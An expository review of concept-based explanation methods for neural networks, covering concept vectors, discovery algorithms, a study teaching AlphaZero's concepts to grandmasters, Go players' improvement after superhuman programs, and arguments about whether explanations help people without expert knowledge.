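# Concept Explanations in Domains Where People Have No Expert Knowledge

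## What concept explanations are and what it means to lack expert knowledge

A concept explanation explains a neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are patterns that the network represents internally and that affect its output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", a concept explanation might attribute the label to stripes and show the reader several striped photographs. Older methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the decision, which shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review of the field, argues for using concepts because people often reason by grouping similar examples.

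Much of the evidence that concept explanations work comes from subjects the audience already knew, such as household objects, or x-rays shown to radiologists. It is far less clear whether these explanations help a person who lacks the relevant knowledge, or a research community where no one has it.

### Activations, concept vectors and prototypes

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each unit in the layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A concept vector is a direction in that space that represents a concept. An input's score on the concept is the dot product of its activations and the concept vector, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

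Take a toy layer with three units, and suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "striped".

| Photograph | Activations | Score on "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (3, 4, 1) | 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5.0 |
| Tiger | (3, 1, 4) | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6 |
| Cow | (1, 0, 5) | 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 |

All three activation vectors have the same length (the square root of 26, about 5.1), so the scores differ only because the vectors point in different directions. The zebra photograph scores highest, so a researcher who wanted to show what the direction stands for would use the photograph as a prototype, an input that scores very high on a concept and serves as an example of it. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the prototypes come from a whole dataset, but the arithmetic is the same.

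Seeing a direction's coordinates, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), would not help a viewer, so the viewer is shown a handful of photographs and must work out which of their shared properties the direction tracks. Photographs of zebras, for example, may share not only stripes but also four legs, dry grass and sunlight. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes this as explanation by "ostensive definition", or pointing at instances. Much of the debate is about what a viewer must already know to identify the concept from the examples.

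### Predefined concepts

In the earlier methods, people supplied the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To get one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane and points toward the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the analyst then checks whether moving the activations slightly along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's importance for the class is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. Since even random photographs yield a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose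 share differs reliably from one half.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named human concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and to tell apart 200 species of birds using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Models that learned concepts and answers jointly did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441) and slightly worse on the birds (19.9% of photographs misclassified against 17.5%). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that one concept, and the model recomputes the grade. However, a network trained to predict a named concept may not have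 learned what people mean by it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts of such models back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

Both methods use predefined concepts, which people name and label before training or probing the network, so somebody has to know in advance which concepts are worth asking about. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may pick the wrong ones. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the chosen concepts may hold too little information for the task or may not be learnable from the available data. Discovered concepts don't require this advance knowledge, because an algorithm extracts them from the network without anyone defining or labelling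 them first.

### Three ways of discovering concepts

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, clusters pieces of images. It takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, so that the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, passes it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. ACE then drops segments that are far from their centre and ranks the remaining clusters with the importance test of Kim and colleagues. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training photographs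 and found a jersey in 48 of them. Readers learned something new about the network from this result, but they already had the concept of a jersey.

A segment in ACE belongs to exactly one cluster, although a single piece of a photograph can show fur and shadow together. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, lifted this restriction by factorising the activations. Their algorithm takes crops of the images that the network assigns to a class and stacks the crops' activations, all of them zero or positive, as the rows of a matrix A. It then searches for two much smaller matrices, U and W, also without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

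A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0, minimising ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. In the toy layer, let W hold "striped", (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a second concept, (0, 0, 1). The zebra's activations are exactly 5 parts "striped" plus 1 part of the second concept. The cow's are approximated by 0.6 parts "striped" plus 5 parts of the second concept, which gives (0.36, 0.48, 5) instead of (1, 0, 5), so the two concepts miss a little of the cow's activations. The parts equal the dot-product scores here only because the two vectors are perpendicular and of length one. In general, the algorithm has to solve for them. Because there are no negative entries, concepts can't cancel each other, and an image can be read as a sum of parts.

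A sparse autoencoder arrives at a similar decomposition by training a second network on the activations of the first. As De Santis and colleagues set it out, an encoder turns an activation vector a into another list h, usually a longer one, and a decoder rebuilds a from h:

h = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), and â = Dh + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, averaged over the dataset. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of h, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets, and it pushes the autoencoder to use only a few entries for each input. Ideally, each entry then responds to a single concept, and the matching column of D is that concept's vector. Researchers make h longer than a because they hypothesise that networks represent more concepts in a layer than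 the layer has units. Earlier researchers made h up to 256 times as long as a, but De Santis and colleagues stopped at 4 times to keep the later labelling manageable.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all of these methods solve one problem under different constraints. Each writes the activations as combinations of a few directions. K-means allows one direction per input, CRAFT allows any non-negative amounts, and the sparse autoencoder allows a few directions at a time. The constraint affects which concepts come out. On three image networks, the researchers compared k-means and non-negative factorisation with principal component analysis, which requires only that the directions be perpendicular. Principal components rebuilt the activations best but changed most when the extraction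 was repeated on other subsets of the images, while k-means was the most stable but rebuilt them worst. The researchers favoured non-negative factorisation as a compromise and because people find its concepts easy to interpret, so human judgement influenced their choice of algorithm.

### Who lacks the knowledge, and what the explanation is for

The phrase "no expert knowledge" covers three situations. In the first, experts exist but the user is untrained, like a layperson looking at knee x-rays. In the second, the domain has experts, but a discovered concept is new even to them. For example, researchers extracted concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In the third, the domain has no experts, so nobody can yet say which answers are right, or why, without waiting for outcomes or running experiments. A network that predicts which of two untested compounds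 will be stable would be an example if no chemist could do better than guessing.

In experiments with laypeople or grandmasters, the experimenter has a reliable way to check answers. A radiologist can grade a layperson's reading of an x-ray, and a chess engine stronger than any human can evaluate a grandmaster's move. The experimenter can also use these sources to discard a concept that is really an artefact, pick prototypes that show the concept clearly, and correct a learner who has drawn the wrong lesson. Grandmasters also know a great deal about chess and can play out a line to see what an unfamiliar idea achieves. A domain without experts lacks both the reliable check and most of this surrounding knowledge, so success with laypeople or grandmasters is only indirect evidence about it. Such success shows that examples transmitted a pattern under favourable conditions. Failure is perhaps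 more informative, because if laypeople cannot use an explanation that an expert has vetted, it is hard to see why people with no expert to turn to should do better. Even that inference is loose, since the people working in a domain without experts would probably be trained scientists with time and instruments, not recruits to an online study.

What counts as help also depends on the use.

| Use of the explanation | What the person does with it | What would show that it helped |
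|---|---|---|
| Advice on one case | Decides whether to follow the model's answer on the input at hand | Complementary performance: person and model together do better than either alone |
| Teaching a lasting skill | Learns to apply the concept unaided | The person does better on new cases once model and explanation are gone |
| Suggesting a hypothesis for research | Treats the concept as a guess about the subject matter | An experiment or later data bear the guess out |

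Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. The radiologist who corrects the model about a bone spur improves one grade but may learn nothing. A student can learn to sort images just as the network does, including its mistakes. The main danger with advice is overreliance, which means following the model's answer when it is wrong. A high error rate is acceptable in hypotheses that a research group can test easily, but not in advice to patients.

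### Recognition and prior knowledge

Researchers usually call a discovered concept meaningful because viewers recognise it. Ghorbani and colleagues' definition requires that different people attach similar meanings to a concept's examples. In their test, 30 participants compared four segments from one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. When they had to describe their choice in one word, 56% on average used the most frequent word or a synonym. Even on easy material, participants agreed only loosely. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which are different concepts when applied to a new photograph.

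The same standard applies to other steps. When people cannot make sense of a concept, Fel and colleagues' method, CRAFT, uses an earlier layer of the network to split it into finer ones. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model summarises each sparse-autoencoder concept from its top-scoring images, and the method then favours concepts that are "visually identifiable". De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, name each concept from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. They caution that the name is "only a hypothesis". Names produced by a language model still depend on what people already know, because the model's vocabulary comes from human writing.

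Recognition is a sensible filter for everyday photographs, but it depends on what the viewer already knows. Someone who has never heard of bone spurs sees an uneven edge. A concept new to everybody would tend to fail the one-word test, however useful it was, because participants would have no word to agree on. Kim and colleagues described interpretation as a translation from the network's space of activations into a space of human concepts. On that view, a concept that no human has cannot be translated until somebody learns it. A cluster that nobody recognises may be noise, a by-product of how the algorithm cut up the images, or something the network has picked up and people have not, and the recognition test does not show which.

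Kim and colleagues' medical case illustrates what an expert adds. They examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found that, for mild cases, it gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network tended to grade mild cases too high, and the doctor they consulted said she would want it to give the aneurysms less weight. A reader who didn't know the grading rules could not have told from the same numbers that the aneurysms had too much weight. Recognizing a concept can also mislead experts. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones the network uses, so an explanation based on familiar concepts can still lack faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the network computes.

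Some tests require less understanding from the viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues also had participants find the one image in six that did not belong. They succeeded on 99% of the questions built from ACE's concepts and 97% of those built from hand-labelled concepts. A person can spot the odd image without knowing what the other five show. But the test relies on visual similarity, and an untrained person has much less to go on when comparing chess positions or tables of blood values. Yeh and colleagues proposed the completeness score, which needs no viewer. It is the accuracy attainable from the concept scores alone divided by the accuracy of the full network, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. If the network is right in 90% of cases, the concepts alone allow 80%, and guessing gives 50%, completeness is 30/40, or 0.75. They add that when a highly complete set makes no sense to people,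 the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. A researcher with such a set would have reason to think there is something to learn but would still lack a way to learn it.

The people who built these methods raised the question themselves. Kim and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that concepts from a network with superhuman performance might help people improve their own abilities. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar left open why people can understand some directions in activation space and not others, whether people can learn new concepts from training examples that such a direction separates, and whether concepts can transfer knowledge from a superhuman model to people. They also noted that concept explanations had succeeded especially with highly skilled professionals who had established concepts, for instance in medicine, where these questions are least pressing.

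Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) wrote *Concept Activation Regions* with tasks in mind about which people know little or nothing. Training a model on predefined concepts assumes that the relevant ones are known. If they aren't, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest training the network on the task first and analysing it for concepts afterwards. They demonstrated this, however, with concepts that doctors already knew. They trained a network to predict deaths in a dataset of 171,942 men with prostate cancer and found that its activations separated the five grades doctors use, with accuracies of 90% to 100%. The network's input included the two scores from which doctors work out the grade, and Crabbé and van der Schaar knew to look for the grades because the grading system existed.

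There are four competing views on what to do when people lack expert knowledge. The first is that people can learn a machine's concepts from well-chosen examples, including concepts nobody has named. The second is that explanations help only people who have some task-specific intuition, meaning a prior belief about how the inputs relate to the right answers, because without it they cannot tell a good reason from a bad one. The third is that machine concepts differ enough from human ones that people need new words for them. The fourth is that a discovered concept is a hypothesis to be judged by experiment, whether or not anyone recognises the concept.

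## The view that people can learn machine concepts from examples

Optimists about concept explanations think a person can learn a concept that only a machine has, without a name or definition for it, if somebody extracts it and picks good examples. Their best evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports how many puzzles each of the four players solved.

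### What people know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues represent knowledge of a domain as two overlapping circles. H is everything people know about the domain, including what that knowledge enables them to do, and M is the same for the machine. The overlap, M∩H, is shared knowledge. M−H is what only the machine knows, and the researchers tried to teach people some of it. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022).

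There is good evidence that human and machine concepts overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

The evidence for M−H is less direct. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. A network that used its own concepts in the deeper layers would produce this pattern, but so might one whose deeper layers discard information they no longer need to choose a move.

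Schut and colleagues looked for M−H by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They passed 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had nearly equal ranks (728 and 730), so the differences were not due to a wider variety of boards in AlphaZero's games. The researchers therefore searched these two layers for concepts.

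The extra directions amount to about 5% in one layer and 3% in the other, and the comparison does not show that any of them is useful. It also does not show that grandmasters lack the corresponding ideas, because game records contain only what people chose to play, and a player may know an idea and reject it.

Schut and colleagues suspected that the world's best chess players could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts in M−H if they had help. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what the learner can do with help. Chess coaches already teach by example, giving students sets of puzzles on one theme, such as sacrifices. Puzzles also avoid a problem with verbal descriptions, which tend to make a new idea sound like an old one. Other researchers conclude from this problem that people need new words for machine concepts,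 while Schut and colleagues try to teach the concepts without words.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero's plans

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. It ends with one preferred line of play and many others that it explored and rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers a line for some reason, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find the direction, they solve an optimisation problem:

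minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

The vector v is the concept vector, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves along the preferred line and a rejected line. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one at every step. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most entries at zero. This fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge", which should contain nothing superfluous.

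This example uses a toy layer with three units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the example requires the preferred line to score higher by at least 1 at each step.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 2, 5) | (2, 1, 3) | (−1, 1, 2) |

The vector (1, 2, 0) meets the requirement because it puts the preferred line ahead by exactly 1 at both steps, but its entries add up to 3. The vector (0, 0, 0.5) gives the same margins with a sum of 0.5, so the optimisation selects it. It uses just the third unit, the only one that is higher along the preferred line at both steps.

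The real layers have 16,384 units, and one pair of lines supplies only a handful of conditions, so many vectors would satisfy them. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because its preference between them may be arbitrary. They reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

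Nobody labels the positions, but the researchers do choose which ones to search. To find advanced ideas, they took positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

Once the researchers have a vector for a concept, they search for other positions in which it also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. Each of these positions, together with the plan that follows from it, is a prototype of the concept. In one prototype, White has a queen and rook aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way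 to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors found this way are of little use because they either represent ideas people already have or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues filter them twice, and neither filter depends on whether a person recognises the concept.

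The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The student is a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. It can already play chess, but it chooses the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. The researchers train the student to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measure how often the two choose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they train another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

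Students that trained on prototypes learned faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

In the comparison between students, those that trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than those that trained on random positions, so some of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may be more instructive than the average position regardless of what they have in common, and the same could be true for a human learner.

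The second filter tests whether a concept is new. Schut and colleagues take the activations from human games and find the directions that best summarise them, then do the same for AlphaZero's games. They try to rebuild the concept vector from each set of directions and subtract one error from the other:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

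Each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the closest vector that the k directions can form. For example, if the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the concept's novelty is 0.08. A concept passes only if its novelty is above zero for every k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one.

| Stage | Concepts left from 1,000 candidates |
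|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 |
| After the teachability filter | 24 |
| After the novelty filter | about 17 |

The novelty score has the same weakness as the comparison of ranks, because it measures what is rare in human games and cannot show whether people already know a concept. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty to people is partly subjective. A concept may resemble several familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term gain, and still be new in the situations where it applies.

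### The test with four grandmasters

The test had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster chose a move in a set of puzzles and wrote down their reasoning. In the second, the grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the main continuations. In the third, the grandmaster solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. The players never saw the puzzles labeled by concept, so they had to work out for themselves what the puzzles had in common.

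Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers gave every player different concepts because they did not know beforehand which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. This design makes it impossible to tell whether a player did well because the concept was easy or because the player learned quickly.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
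|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth player gained only one puzzle. (The preprint gives this player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16.) Together they gained 22 percentage points. If every puzzle were an independent trial, the standard error of that gain would be

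√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.09

which makes the 95% margin about 18 points either way. The true gain could then be anything from 4 points to 40. Puzzles that share a player and a concept are not really independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Much of the gain also comes from the first player. Without that player, the other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a gain of 16 points with a margin of 21, which is compatible with no improvement at all.

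Schut and colleagues also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on 8 of them, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks like a mistake, because the standard error of the mean cannot be lower than about 0.3 given that average and that split. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. They call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

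One of the concepts that a grandmaster did learn involves small, quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero also puts the bishop on e3, but first plays it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, so that Black will push a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to e3. The only difference is that the black pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which leaves the king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

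In another puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and many moves later sacrifices a pawn directly in front of its king. The grandmaster said the queen move was useful but called the pawn advance it prepared "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching phase and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that readers may not see what the two puzzles have in common. To look for further clues, they measured how the concept relates to ones that chess players already have, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. Both are elementary ideas, so the novelty is probably in how AlphaZero combines them and the positions where it does so. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero generally differs from people in this way. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of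 the board to the other, whereas people learn early which ideas belong in which positions.

Teaching failed for the five concepts on which scores stayed level or fell. Schut and colleagues mention that players may have overthought some puzzles, that some puzzles are harder than others, and that some concepts are harder to teach. With only four puzzles before teaching and four after, a single hard puzzle can turn a gain into a loss, so these results do not show that people cannot learn the five concepts. The gains on the other eight may also reflect differences in puzzle difficulty.

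### Other explanations for the improvement

After a dozen puzzles with strange-looking answers, the grandmasters may have learned to distrust obvious moves in general rather than learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas all the time, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but the grandmaster who put the bishop on its natural square had evidently not looked far enough the first time. Teaching another group of grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this explanation. The study made that comparison only for the student networks.

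A chess blogger raises a different doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. The blogger argues that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. AlphaZero calculates far more than any person can. In the bishop puzzle, every grandmaster knows that one can provoke a weakening pawn move. To judge whether it is worth doing here, a player must see that a queen sacrifice works with the pawn on one square and fails with the pawn on the next. If the blogger is right, the grandmasters lacked calculating power, and AlphaZero had no extra concept to give them. However, this objection explains the low scores before teaching better than the improvement afterwards. A morning of puzzles would not make a world champion calculate faster. It might change which moves the player chooses to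 calculate, though, and a chess coach might count that as learning a concept.

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not necessarily the same as stronger play. A different move that was nearly as good would have counted as an error. This is a minor worry in chess, because AlphaZero is far stronger than the players. But in a domain without experts, people could improve on the same kind of test while learning the model's mistakes.

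For people without expert knowledge, the study's most important limitation is that its pupils were among the best chess players alive. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could learn knowledge from M−H, and they note that other groups may need a teaching method other than prototypes. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's line can work out why the alternatives fail, whereas a beginner would see only that a bishop moved forward and back. The study therefore supports the claim that examples can teach experts concepts that are new to them, but it gives little reason to expect that examples would work for untrained users.

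### Go players who learned from watching good moves

The history of Go offers much more data on whether people can learn from a superhuman program, although nobody extracted any concepts for the players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. A human move gets a quality score of 97 if it leaves the player with a chance of winning 3 percentage points lower than KataGo's move would.

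Quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced an unrecorded sequence and compared the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves. The table is derived from their estimates, which adjust for the player and the move number.

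| Quality relative to other moves before superhuman AI, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before the programs appeared, novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves on average. Afterwards they were only 0.1 points worse, because novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

Professionals may simply have memorised the programs' moves. Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, which could mean that people copy them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied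 better when an opponent departed from the program's line. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if played before 2016, so that a move copied from a program would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out some memorisation. A professional could have memorised KataGo's second choice or a move recommended by a different program, and the first test would count either as a departure from KataGo. Corner sequences also recur on boards that are new as a whole, so a player can use a memorised pattern at move 30. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation. They also leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions or merely accompanied them.

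There is also evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed elite play, describes research in which move quality stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above where it started. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the free program. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers are close to the comparison group that the AlphaZero study lacked, although they differed from their peers in more than access to software.

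The Go evidence strongly supports half of the optimists' claim, that experts can learn from machines. Professionals across the field absorbed knowledge from programs and used it in positions that no program had shown them. The evidence is a problem for the other half, that concepts help, because the professionals improved without being given any. They had years to study a program that showed them good moves and estimated the chance of winning.

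The grandmasters in the chess study were also watching good moves, since they saw only AlphaZero's lines during the teaching phase. The concept vector was used only to select the positions, so the concept's value is how much more a learner gains from those positions than from arbitrary ones. This difference was large for the student networks, but nobody measured it for the grandmasters.

Well-chosen examples could still be very useful if they help people learn faster. The Go professionals took almost two years to gain two points in their chance of winning across ordinary games, whereas the grandmasters' scores for agreeing with AlphaZero on selected puzzles rose after 12 to 16 examples each. These two measures are not comparable. The Go professionals also had the advantage of being able to try their own move and see how the program answered it, which the grandmasters could not do. Schut and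 colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction to future studies so that a player can find out why AlphaZero rejected a move.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of how openings have changed over the centuries, reports that amateurs as well as professionals have noticeably improved with Go programs as tutors. This makes it less likely that only elite players can learn from a superhuman machine. But a Go amateur who studies with a program knows the rules, can follow an argument about a position and finds out at the end of each game who won, while someone looking at an unfamiliar kind of medical scan may have none of these advantages.

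### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

Some AI safety researchers have a further reason to hope that people can learn machine concepts. If an AI system becomes so capable that people can no longer judge its actions, its developers could choose never to let it act. They would train it to model some part of the world, study what it has learned, and make the decisions themselves. This proposal is known as microscope AI because people would use the model to see things they could not see before. A model that people only inspect has fewer ways to do harm, and the people who act on its knowledge would understand the reasons for their decisions.

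Microscope AI would need methods that work without human labels, since people cannot label concepts they do not know. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should continue to work on superhuman systems. The AlphaZero study provides an early example of such a method working on a superhuman system, in a game with clear rules.

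The proposal also works only if people learn most of what matters, and learn it quickly enough to be useful. After the teaching phase, the four grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles. A team that relied on them to carry out AlphaZero's ideas would play worse than AlphaZero, and developers who relied on people in this way for safety would have to accept a similar loss of performance.

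## The view that explanations help only people who already know something

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew enough chess to work out why the obvious alternatives failed. Sceptics think people can't use explanations without such knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a proof that without it an explanation of a model cannot help anyone see when the model is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue from earlier experiments that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. Most of the explanations discussed in these papers highlight important words or features, but the arguments apply equally to concepts that an algorithm extracts from a network.

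### True answers, model answers and errors

Chen and colleagues separate three things that a person might understand. The task boundary, f, is the rule that links every input to its true answer. The model boundary, g, links every input to the model's answer. Model error marks the inputs on which the two disagree:

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

If every medical scan were a point on a sheet of paper, one line could separate the scans that show a tumour from the healthy ones, and a second line could separate the scans the model calls tumours from the rest. The model's errors would be the points between the two lines. A person can know exactly where the second line is without having any idea where the first one is.

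Experimenters have measured all three kinds of understanding, often without distinguishing them. Asking participants to predict the model's output tests whether they understand the model boundary. Asking them to make a final decision with the model's help tests whether they understand the task boundary, and recording when they follow the model tests whether they can recognise its errors. Chen and colleagues sorted 32 experimental papers by these three kinds of understanding and knew of no quantitative measure that fell outside them.

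Chen and colleagues call a task an emulation task when people set the standard themselves. Errors in these tasks are easy to see. For example, if a model files a football report under "cooking", a reader knows at once that it is wrong. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting who will reoffend, people do not already know the answers. The impossibility result matters for discovery tasks, which include every task in a domain without experts.

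### Why the explanation does not reveal the errors

Chen and colleagues set out their argument as a causal diagram. The table lists the diagram's main links, with X for the input, Y for the true answer, Ŷ for the model's answer, Z for whether the model errs, and E for the explanation. H is the person's task-specific intuition, and a superscript H on a variable marks the person's own guess at it.

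| Link | What it means |
|---|---|
| X and Y, through f | The input and its true answer go together according to the task boundary |
| X → Ŷ, through g | The model computes its answer from the input |
| g → E | The explanation comes from the model |
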